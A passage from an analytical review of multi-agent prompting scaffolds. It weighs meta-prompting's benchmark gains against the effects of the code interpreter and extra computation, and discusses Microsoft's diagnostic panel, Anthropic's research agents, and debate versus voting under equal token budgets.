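A model can write such a program without a team of experts. *Buffer of Thoughts* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-4's results on the same tasks with program-aided prompting, in which the model writes a program in a single call and an interpreter runs it. With this method, GPT-4 scored 64.0% on the Game of 24 and 47.3% on the Python puzzles, close to meta-prompting's 67.0% and 45.8%. On Word Sorting it was about 6 points behind. But it scored only 10.8% on chess and 36.2% on sonnets, which are poorly suited to a program. Meta-prompting lets the coordinator decide whether to use code, which looks like an advantage over always writing a program.

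The coordinator didn't always choose well. Suzgun and Kalai had expected GPT-4 to solve Geometric Shapes by writing code to work out what each line of SVG draws, but it didn't. In the runs without Python, it mostly called graphic designers and geometers. Suzgun and Kalai suggest an expert in SVG visualisation might have been a better choice.

### Rounds, refusals and costs

With Python available, the coordinator took an average of 3.31 rounds on Word Sorting, 3.48 on chess, about 3.5 on the Game of 24 and arithmetic, and 6.07 on the Python puzzles. The illustrated puzzle, with its five experts, is therefore a much longer session than most. If a round is one pass through the loop, and every pass except the last calls an expert, 3.5 rounds take about six model calls and 6.07 rounds take about eleven, compared with one for standard prompting.

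Meta-prompting also produced more reports of no solution. There were 9 among the 100 Game of 24 puzzles with Python and 15 without it, compared with 2 under standard prompting. Among the 250 chess positions, there were 10 with Python and 12 without. All of these problems had solutions, but Suzgun and Kalai argue that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

That is partly reasonable. Of the 100 Game of 24 answers with Python, 67 were right, 9 were abstentions and 24 were wrong, compared with 95 wrong under standard prompting. However, some of the abstentions were false, because the model wrote that no solution existed for the given numbers instead of honestly reporting "No valid solution found".

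Suzgun and Kalai list cost as the first limitation. The coordinator makes several calls and rereads a growing history each time, so long sessions quickly become expensive. Yang and colleagues report that their own method, which stores and reuses solution templates, costs 12% of the average for methods with many calls, including meta-prompting. Meta-prompting's calls also have to run one after another, because each depends on the previous reply. Suzgun and Kalai suggest that later versions could summarise the history or consult several experts at once.

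The separate contexts cause a more basic problem. Experts see only the text that the coordinator puts inside triple quotation marks, and the coordinator sometimes left out information they needed. This can't happen in SPP, because all its personas share one text. Isolation protects an expert from earlier mistakes but makes it depend on how well the coordinator describes the problem.

This may partly explain why GPT-3.5 gained less. Meta-prompting improved its results on sonnets and chess, but did not consistently beat the simpler methods on other tasks, notably Word Sorting and arithmetic. Suzgun and Kalai suggest that GPT-3.5 was worse at playing roles and at handling long histories, and that the benefits might grow with larger models.

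Another response is to train the coordinator. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), from Sakana AI, describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to split up problems and delegate the parts to stronger models. It answers simple factual questions in one step and sets up planners, executors and verifiers for hard coding problems. The system scored 87.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and outperformed every individual model in its pool. This supports the general idea of a coordinator but is less informative about meta-prompting, where the coordinator has no special training and all the experts are copies of one model.

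### Later runs of the same tasks

No one seems to have rerun all seven conditions on a newer model. *Buffer of Thoughts* has a column of meta-prompting scores for GPT-4, but seven of the eight match the original paper to the decimal, so they are probably copies, like the SPP scores in AutoAgents and XAgents. The exception is Geometric Shapes, at 78.2% instead of 59.2%, which Yang and colleagues don't explain. Their expert-prompting column contains the better of the original static and dynamic scores for each task.

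They do add two tasks that the original lacked. Meta-prompting raised GPT-4's score from 71.1% to 88.6% on questions about a table of penguins, and from 68.4% to 79.2% on working out dates. Program-aided prompting, which uses a single call with an interpreter, again did about as well, scoring 93.3% and 76.2%.

Yuan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Reversal of Thought*, come closest to a replication. They tested meta-prompting on all eight tasks with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, adding one or two worked examples to the prompt. These are their results with one example:

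| Task | GPT-4, original paper | GPT-4, Yuan and colleagues | GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | GPT-3.5, meta-prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate-in-One | 57.2 | 58.2 | 25.7 | 47.4 |
| Game of 24 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 26.3 | 59.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 59.2 | 76.7 | 50.2 | 69.5 |
| MGSM | 84.8 | 85.1 | 75.0 | 80.3 |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | 90.0 | 89.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 |
| Python Programming Puzzles | 45.8 | 45.0 | 30.1 | 40.2 |
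| Sonnet Writing | 79.6 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 69.5 |
| Word Sorting | 99.6 | 97.6 | 71.9 | 90.0 |

Apart from Geometric Shapes, the GPT-4 scores are all within 2.4 points of the originals, which partly confirms that the published figures are repeatable on that model. The GPT-3.5 results differ more, with gains on every task, including 18 points on Word Sorting and 9 on arithmetic, the two tasks that Suzgun and Kalai singled out as disappointing for GPT-3.5. The worked example may have helped the weaker model, and Yuan and colleagues also had another language model, OpenAI's o1, judge the answers.

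The GPT-3.5 gains deserve little weight, though, until someone replicates them. *MDToC* (2025), which tests a different prompting method, reports that GPT-3.5 scores 3% on the Game of 24 with chain-of-thought and 6% with five worked examples, far below the 26.3% in the table. Yuan and colleagues write that they used 1,000 Game of 24 puzzles, yet every score they report for the game matches a whole number of puzzles out of 99 (with one example) or 98 (with two), as it would if they had started with 100 and set the examples aside.

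Later models have results only on the Game of 24. *MDToC* reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored 10% with standard prompting and 9% with chain-of-thought. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) also found that GPT-4o scored about 10%, on the same 100 puzzles the meta-prompting paper used. They then gave the model a memory that carried over between puzzles. Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tried every combination, saved it to memory, and reused it for the remaining puzzles. Its score rose to 99% without a team of experts.

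With the same instructions and interpreter but an empty memory, GPT-4o scored 19%. The model evidently had to use Python consistently, since access alone was not enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14% with the memory. *Meta Prompting for AI Systems* reports that a single model-written program solved all 1,362 puzzles in a larger set, but notes that this figure needs re-verification.

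Suzgun and colleagues left out two other sources of the original tasks, MGSM and the BIG-Bench Hard collection, because models already scored near the maximum on them. Those two sources supplied four of the eight meta-prompting tasks, so a rerun on a current model could show little gain on half of the tasks.

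## What the meta-prompting average is made of

The headline result for meta-prompting is an average over eight tasks, and most of the gain comes from the Python interpreter. Suzgun and Kalai publish the score on each task and the averages over all eight. The breakdowns below are calculated from those scores and do not appear in their paper.

The eight scores for meta-prompting with Python add up to 583.2, and those for standard prompting add up to 438.1. Dividing by eight gives averages of 72.9% and 54.8%, a gain of 18.1 points. This matches the paper's table but not its abstract, which gives 17.1. The abstract's margin over dynamic expert prompting is also a point too low, but its margin over SPP is correct. An error in the meta-prompting average would have shifted all three margins, so the mismatch must come from the standard and dynamic expert baselines. It could be a subtraction error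 or a leftover from earlier runs.

A difference of one point matters little here, but the abstract's figures are the ones that get repeated. Suzgun and Kalai give them on their project page, and so does *AI within an AI*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, which writes the first as "17.1 percent". A reader who took that as a relative gain would put meta-prompting at about 64%, almost 9 points too low.

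### Separating the interpreter from the rest

Suzgun and Kalai ran meta-prompting with and without Python, so the gain over standard prompting can be split into two parts. The scaffold alone added 6.6 points, and the Python interpreter added another 11.5, or 63% of the total gain.

| Task | Gain without Python | Added by Python | Total gain | Share of all gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate-in-One | 20.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 14% |
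| Game of 24 | 8.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 44% |
| Geometric Shapes | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2% |
| MGSM | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | 0.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 4% |
| Python Programming Puzzles | 1.6 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 10% |
| Sonnet Writing | 15.6 | 2.0 | 17.6 | 12% |
| Word Sorting | 3.6 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Average | 6.6 | 11.5 | 18.1 | |

The Game of 24 accounts for 44% of the total gain (64.0 / 145.1). Without it, the average gain over the other seven tasks is 81.1 / 7 = 11.6 points, with 6.4 from the scaffold alone and 5.2 from Python. Python's large share of the overall average therefore depends on this one game.

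The game is an extreme case of a task that suits code. *PEA* (2025) tested models on the 100 hardest puzzles in a larger collection. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 60 of them with chain-of-thought, while a method in which a program lists and checks every expression solved all 100 with every model tested. A set of eight tasks will favour any method that can run code much more if it includes this game.

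Still, the gains with Python came from more than one task. The median gain was 16.2 points, not far below the mean. Without Python, the median was only 2.6 points, because chess and sonnets account for more than two thirds of the total gain.

### The comparison without Python

No baseline had an interpreter, so the fairest comparison in the table uses the version of meta-prompting without one. That version beat standard prompting by 6.6 points, SPP by 3.6 and zero-shot chain-of-thought by 2.3. The 2.3-point margin is the most informative, because zero-shot chain-of-thought only adds one sentence to the prompt.

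Chess accounts for more than all of it. Meta-prompting without Python beat chain-of-thought by 24.4 points on Checkmate-in-One, and its differences on the other seven tasks add up to −6.1. These are the averages with some tasks left out:

| Tasks included | Standard | Chain-of-thought | SPP | Meta-prompting, no Python | Meta-prompting with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 54.8 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 72.9 |
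| Without Game of 24 | 62.2 | 66.0 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Without Checkmate-in-One | 57.4 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 75.1 |
| Without Geometric Shapes | 54.5 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 61.8 | 74.9 |

Without chess, meta-prompting averages 62.0%, slightly behind both chain-of-thought and SPP. Dropping a method's best task after seeing the scores is a little unfair to that method. Dropping Geometric Shapes, the best task for chain-of-thought, instead raises meta-prompting's lead from 2.3 points to 4.2.

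Even for these eight tasks, luck in the choice of questions could just about explain the lead, which has a standard error of at least 1.2 points if the scores are independent. But Suzgun and Kalai present meta-prompting as a general-purpose method, and for that claim the choice of tasks matters more. The differences between meta-prompting and chain-of-thought range from −10.8 to +24.4 points across the tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of what people might ask, the standard error of the average difference would be about 3.6 points, which is larger than the lead. They weren't, so this is only a rough guide.

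### The missing Python baseline

The 11.5 points are what Python added to meta-prompting. They don't show what it would have added to a single model, because Suzgun and Kalai tested only three of the four possible combinations:

| | No interpreter | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, standard prompting | 54.8 | not tested |
| Meta-prompting | 61.4 | 72.9 |

If the two effects add up, the missing score for a single model with Python is 54.8 + 11.5 = 66.3, and the scaffold adds 6.6 points with or without Python. If the single model used Python as effectively as the coordinator did, it would score closer to 72.9, and the scaffold would add little. If it rarely used the interpreter, its score would stay near 54.8, and most of the 18.1 points would depend on the scaffold.

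The program-aided results from Yang and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. Python raised meta-prompting's score by more than 5 points on four tasks (the Game of 24, Word Sorting, the Python puzzles and arithmetic). On those four, GPT-4 averaged 49.6% with standard prompting, 73.0% when it wrote one program in a single call, and 75.6% with meta-prompting and Python. The single program therefore achieved 23.4 points of the 26.0-point gain, or 90%.

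On the other four tasks, writing a program lowered scores. It scored 72.0% on MGSM, for example, against 84.4% for standard prompting, and it averaged only 57.8% over all eight tasks. A system that wrote programs only for the four computational tasks and reasoned step by step on the rest would average 68.8%, which is 4.1 points less than meta-prompting with Python. Most of the remaining difference again comes from chess. This estimate assumes that the system picks the right approach for each task. It also combines runs by two teams, who may have used different versions of GPT-4.

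The baselines also used less computation. They made one or two model calls per question, while meta-prompting made roughly six to eleven on the tasks with published round counts. No baseline was given the same number of calls to use on repeated attempts or a majority vote. Even the 6.6-point gain without Python therefore combines the effect of roles with the effect of generating more text. Later experiments with equal budgets address this directly.

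### Did SPP see a worked Game of 24?

SPP's 25.0% on the Game of 24 was the best result without an interpreter. The original SPP prompt includes a worked example of that game, so if Suzgun and Kalai kept it, SPP was the only method with a demonstration of this game, which is one of the eight tasks.

Suzgun and Kalai describe their baselines as "task-agnostic, zero-shot versions", which might suggest that they removed the worked example. But Wang and colleagues call SPP zero-shot with both of its worked examples in place, so the label fits either version. Suzgun and Kalai released their prompts and outputs, which should settle the question. Until someone checks them, the 25.0% is weak evidence that a conversation between personas helps with this kind of search.

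Leaving out the Game of 24 avoids the problem, but it widens meta-prompting's lead over SPP from 3.6 to 6.2 points without Python and narrows it from 15.2 to 11.3 points with Python. The second example in the SPP prompt, a poem that must include certain words, resembles the sonnet task but gave no visible advantage there, since SPP scored 73.2% and a static expert with no examples scored 74.0%.

### What the scaffold can still take credit for

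The chess result is evidence for meta-prompting, since the score rose by 20.8 points and Python added nothing. The sonnet score rose by 15.6 points without Python, but a single static expert gained 12.0 points, so most of that improvement didn't need a coordinator.

The chess result shows that something other than the interpreter helped, but it may have been the extra calls. Yang and colleagues also report scores for tree-of-thoughts prompting, which uses no personas. The model explores several lines of reasoning, rates them and backtracks from the poor ones. This method scored 49.2% on chess, against 36.4% for standard prompting and 57.2% for meta-prompting. A related method that arranges the lines of reasoning in a graph scored 51.4%. Over the eight tasks, tree-of-thoughts averaged 70.4%, 2.5 points below meta-prompting with Python. Suzgun and Kalai note that such search methods need a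 lot of prompt-writing by hand and often suit only particular tasks, while meta-prompting uses one prompt for every task.

The better defence is that deciding when to use a tool is part of a scaffold's job. An interpreter doesn't help a model that doesn't use it, as GPT-4o's 19% on the Game of 24 showed. Suzgun and colleagues also tested a task in which the model fills in the missing operators in an equation such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 45–50% and reached 98–100% once they could store and reuse code. Under the same method, Claude had kept trying to solve the Game of 24 without code, so a model may use code on one arithmetic puzzle but not on a similar one.

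On this view, it is wrong to subtract the 11.5 points and call the remainder the effect of the scaffold. That seems right for someone choosing a system, who cares about its overall performance. But the experts may not have been necessary. The coordinator's instruction recommends Expert Python "especially for computational tasks", and the same advice would fit in a prompt for a single model. Suzgun and Kalai didn't test that prompt, so the advice alone could explain the gain.

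### An experiment that would separate the causes

Four conditions would be enough, with the same model, interpreter, questions and token budget in each:

1. A single model works in one continuous loop, with advice to use code for computation.
2. The same model must also check its answer before finishing, with its whole history in view.
3. A fresh call does the checking instead. It has no persona and sees only the question and the proposed answer.
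4. The full meta-prompting scaffold runs, with its coordinator and named experts.

The difference between conditions 1 and 2 measures how much checking helps, and the difference between 2 and 3 measures how much a separate context helps. Condition 4 adds the personas and the coordinator's freedom to divide the work. Condition 4 should clearly beat condition 3 if roles produce the gains, while condition 1 should already come close to condition 4 if computation and tools produce them. Repeating all four without Python would show whether the scaffold helps more or less when the model can run code.

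The test would need more questions than the original chess test, which had 250. At accuracies near 50%, it takes about 1,600 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, or fewer if the analysis compares the conditions question by question.

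## Coordinators and specialist roles in medical diagnosis and web research

Most of the eight tasks in the meta-prompting paper are short puzzles, which leave little for a coordinator to do. Two systems from 2025 provide stronger evidence for the design because their tasks take many steps and the model has to decide what to find out next. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one model play a panel of five doctors. Anthropic's research system has a lead model direct several others to search the web in parallel.

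### A benchmark of difficult diagnoses

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested MAI-DxO on SDBench, a benchmark they built from 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. The journal selects these cases for their difficulty and teaching value. A case typically opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

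A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original patient never had, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because "not available" would reveal that the line of inquiry was wrong. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as possibly problematic, but found none that gave away the diagnosis.

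Another model, OpenAI's o3, grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5 using a rubric that physicians wrote. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The benchmark also adds up the medical cost of each case, using $300 per visit and a US health system's prices for tests. This total excludes the cost of running the model, which was about 15 cents per case.

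### Five doctors in one model

The panel's designers gave each role a fixed duty:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the favourite, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove it.
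- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would reveal as much, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a discussion, the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if it is confident enough, give a diagnosis. In the budgeted version, a separate model call estimates the cost of the proposed tests, and the panel can then cancel some of them. A diagram in Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* also shows the panel checking its own reasoning before it proceeds.

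Nori and colleagues' paper includes a session about a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, the panel's leading candidates were two rare conditions, IgG4-related disease and Erdheim-Chester disease, followed by lymphoma. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would point to Erdheim-Chester, but that a blood test for IgG4 was quicker and cheaper. The IgG4 level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester became the leading candidate and the panel ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones. Both results, which the Gatekeeper had invented along with the IgG4 level, fitted that disease.

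### The panel against the same model alone

The o3 figures below come from Nori and colleagues. The GPT-5 figures come from the version that *Science* published in October 2026, as reported in a Chinese article, DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026).

| System | Correct diagnoses | Medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3, panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3, panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
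| o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5, panel | 83.2% | $5,430 |

The savings are much larger than the gains in accuracy. With a budget, the o3 panel cut costs by about 70% and was still slightly more accurate than o3 alone. Without a budget, it got 10 more of the 304 cases right than o3 alone, a difference that Nori and colleagues did not find statistically significant. Several panels combined got 21 more right than o3 alone, which was significant. Most other models gained more from a single panel, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

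Nori and colleagues also examined cases where o3 and the panel disagreed. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 focused on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital. It asked the patient about hand sanitizer and confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a total cost of $795. Such examples illustrate how a role could help but don't measure how often it does.

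The panel and the baseline used the same model, cases, Gatekeeper and judge, but very different instructions. The baseline prompt is a few lines long and tells the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. It does not mention cost, rival diagnoses or contradictory evidence. A single model told to consider all three might save much of the same money without role-play, but the main results include no such baseline. They also don't test the panel with a role removed, so they can't show whether a particular role, such as Dr. Challenger, improves the results.

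The two sides also had unequal token budgets. The panel writes out a discussion before each action, and the combined version runs several panels and has another choose among their diagnoses. The natural baseline for the combined version would be several runs of o3 alone with the same final selection. Nori and colleagues reasonably treat the cost of computation as negligible next to the price of a biopsy. This supports using the system but doesn't show that the roles caused the gain.

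To avoid fitting the panel to the test questions, the researchers developed it mainly with GPT-4.1 and held back the 56 newest cases until the design was final. The panel kept its advantage on those cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended.

Results with later models are mixed. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), an article on a French technology site, the panel raised GPT-5.5's score on the journal cases from about 72% to almost 87%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 46.4% to almost 69%. GPT-5.5's gain is hard to interpret because, without the panel, the model did worse than the older GPT-5. The short baseline prompt may have suited GPT-5.5 badly, in which case part of the 15-point gain reflects a weak baseline.

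The *Science* version added a second set of 325 emergency cases. Begeek reports that the panel barely changed accuracy or cost on these cases with either GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. The savings on rare and puzzling diseases may therefore not carry over to ordinary hospital work.

### The comparison with physicians

The 2025 paper is best known for claiming that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians. The 21 physicians in the study, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. They worked only on the 56 newest cases and used the same Gatekeeper through a text chat, with no limit on time or tests. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly because the physicians could have found the published answers online.

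Under these conditions, the physicians got 19.9% of the cases right at an average cost of $2,963, and the best of them reached 41%. The o3 panel without a budget scored 83.9% on the same cases but cost $5,084. The paper's claim that the panel was 20% cheaper than physicians refers to the budgeted version, averaged over all 304 cases.

The *Science* version let some physicians look things up. DoNews reports that these physicians had an average cost of $4,725 and were about 36% accurate, compared with about 22% for those without references. They were still generalists working alone. The Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), citing TechCrunch, points out that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard.

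News coverage such as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) led with the comparison with physicians. That comparison is little help in judging the value of a panel, because GPT-5 alone was already about 43 points ahead of the physicians who could use references, and the panel added only about 4 more. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

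### Tests outside Microsoft

All these MAI-DxO results come from Microsoft's own researchers, but other groups have begun to use the design. *GraphDx* (2026) presents a rival diagnostic system and runs MAI-DxO as a baseline on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3. It uses the same simulated patient, test results and judge for every method, and includes a single model with a direct prompt. This is the right kind of comparison, although the researchers had their own system to promote. It also uses a different simulated clinic, so it does not check the SDBench figures themselves. 박 reports that Microsoft plans to release SDBench's evaluation code and cost estimator to researchers, which should make a direct check easier.

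*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a newer benchmark, could test the panel on more ordinary patients. It turns real emergency visits for chest pain into step-by-step cases, using the evidence the treating team gathered. It accepts any agent design and counts dangerous missed diagnoses as well as accuracy and cost. SDBench has no healthy patients, so it cannot measure how often a system diagnoses disease in healthy people. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, likewise cautions that the panel's results come from a controlled benchmark.

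Microsoft also plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will talk to the system alongside their normal care. The researchers will compare its recommendations with those of physicians. The study will show whether the system is useful, but it won't show whether the panel is necessary unless the researchers also test the underlying model alone.

### A lead model and parallel searchers

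Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the system behind Claude's Research feature, which divides work by topic instead of by profession. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan to memory so that it isn't lost if the context exceeds 200,000 tokens and is truncated. The lead agent then creates subagents, usually three to five at once, each with its own context and search tools. It gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on sources and limits to its task. The subagents search at the same time and report back. The lead agent then either creates more subagents or writes the answer, and a final agent matches the claims to their sources.

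MAI-DxO's designers fixed its roles in advance, unlike in meta-prompting, and in the printed session the doctors' remarks all appear in one message, much as in SPP. Anthropic's system is closer to meta-prompting because a coordinator writes instructions for workers with separate contexts. However, its workers run in parallel, use tools themselves and can be a different model from the coordinator.

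Early versions of Anthropic's system created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic added rules to the prompt that match the number of agents to the difficulty of the task, with one for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

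A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. Anthropic does not report either score or the number of questions. If the scores are percentages, the gain must be relative unless the single agent scored below 10%. If the gain is relative, the single agent scored at most 53%.

In one example, the task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, step by step, and failed. This task is nearly ideal for parallel workers, and Anthropic says the design does best on such broad questions. The design is a poor fit where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, as in most coding.

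The subagents used a smaller model than the single agent did, so the choice of models, if anything, strengthens the case for the multi-agent design. However, the token budgets were not equal. In Anthropic's data, multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about 4 times as many. If the evaluation resembled normal use, the multi-agent system probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic has published example prompts that let others build something similar, but the 90.2% figure comes from its own test, using its own questions.

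### How much the tokens explain

Anthropic's engineers write that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". They base this on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, where token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

Here, "explained" means that scores and token use rose and fell closely together, with a correlation of about 0.9 if the relationship is linear. It doesn't mean that tokens caused 80% of the 90.2% gain, which comes from a different test. The correlation also doesn't show how a single agent would perform with more tokens. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget, so how well a model uses its tokens matters too.

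A system may still need separate contexts to use that many tokens well. A single agent has to fit everything it reads into one context and usually searches in sequence, whereas five subagents can each read a large amount and pass on only a summary. If so, the coordinator helps by providing extra working space, and would help even if every subagent had the same role. Anthropic doesn't report how the single agent would have done with four times its usual budget, or with several attempts and a final step to merge them. Later researchers ran this kind of equal-budget comparison.

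## The case that extra computation explains the gain

A coordinator that consults four experts generates several times as much text as a model that answers once, and it gets several attempts at the problem. Sceptics argue that this extra computation explains the gain, and that a single model allowed as much text and as many attempts would do as well without experts.

### Debate against voting

The earliest tests were of multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The natural comparison is with self-consistency, which takes a vote over independent answers. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang and colleagues compared the two in 2024 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that debate did no better than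 the vote when both methods used the same number of model outputs.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model debate, and also counted the vote the five would have cast before reading each other's answers. That vote takes less computation than the debate because it uses only the first round. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averages the results over 14 pairs of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and the early vote 74.7%. Debate beat a single answer by 4.5 points, but the discussion after the first round lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

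Other results support this. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate always lowered accuracy on a set of common-sense questions. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small models, comparing debates of three debaters and three rounds with a vote over nine answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three sets with room for improvement. It had no advantage over the vote on any of them, and was 2.3 points worse than the vote on common-sense questions. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the debaters repeatedly reread each other's answers.

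One reason may be that debate leads copies of a model to converge on the same mistake. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, debates ended in a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4% of exam questions, while five independent answers agreed on a wrong answer on 2.4%.

Debaters usually all have the same job, though, so these tests are about discussion and not about dividing the work.

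### Why messages cannot add information

In April 2026, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offered a general argument that covers divided work too. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. The agents write M from C, perhaps with some randomness, so M is a function of C and chance. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then states that I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C). It takes three steps to prove:

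1. For someone who already knows C, the messages reveal nothing more about Y, since only C and unrelated chance went into them. In symbols, I(Y; M | C) = 0.
2. The information that C and M carry together is the same whichever comes first, so I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M).
3. The second term on the left is zero and the second term on the right can't be negative, so I(Y; C) is at least as large as I(Y; M).

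Test scores depend on errors rather than information, and Tran and Kiela separately prove the result for errors. Someone who has C can generate the messages M from it by the same process, apply the best possible rule for guessing Y from M, and be right exactly as often as someone who has only M. The best rule for guessing Y from C therefore can't be worse than the best rule for guessing it from M.

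For example, suppose a case file narrows a theft to four suspects. The thief's hair colour rules out two of them, and height identifies the thief from the remaining two. If a detective's summary gives only the hair colour, a perfect reader of the summary will name the thief only half the time, while a perfect reader of the file will always be right.

The proof is sound, but it compares ideal predictors and doesn't include a token budget. The same logic would rule out any benefit from reasoning step by step. A model's reasoning depends only on the question, the model and chance, so it adds no information about the answer. Yet it raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. Reasoning helps because a real model can't work out everything that follows from a question at once. Messages between agents might help in the same way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore treats the ranking of debate and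 voting at equal budgets as a question only experiments can settle.

The argument also assumes that the team starts with only C. This assumption fails if the agents hold different evidence, if one of them can check answers with an outside tool that the single agent lacks, or if they are different models that make different mistakes.

Tran and Kiela themselves discuss another limit, which is that models use long contexts imperfectly. Let C′ be the part of the context that the model effectively uses. The theorem puts both C′ and M below C, but it doesn't rank them against each other. If a model loses track of the relevant facts in a long text, it may do better with a good summary.

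*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) gives an argument that accounts for a token budget. In a context window of fixed size, each of n debaters has to read n − 1 messages of length m, which leaves it (n − 1)m fewer tokens to think with than an independent voter has. Debate can outperform independent voting only if reading the messages raises the accuracy the model is capable of by enough to make up for the lost tokens.

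### The equal-budget experiment

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on two sets of multi-hop questions, FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue. Such a question needs several facts in sequence, for example which river runs through the birthplace of a film's director. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single agent spent the whole budget in one call, while five multi-agent designs divided it:

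- In the sequential design, a planner lists steps, a different agent does each one, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- The subtask-parallel design has a planner split the question into independent parts, which agents work on at the same time.
- Parallel roles gives the full question to a Solver, a Fact Extractor, a Skeptic and a Second Solver, and an aggregator combines their work.
- In the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other, and a judge picks an answer.
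- The ensemble has several agents answer independently before a judge picks.

The budget covers thinking tokens, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. These are average scores, in percent, over the eight pairs of model and question set:

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
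| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
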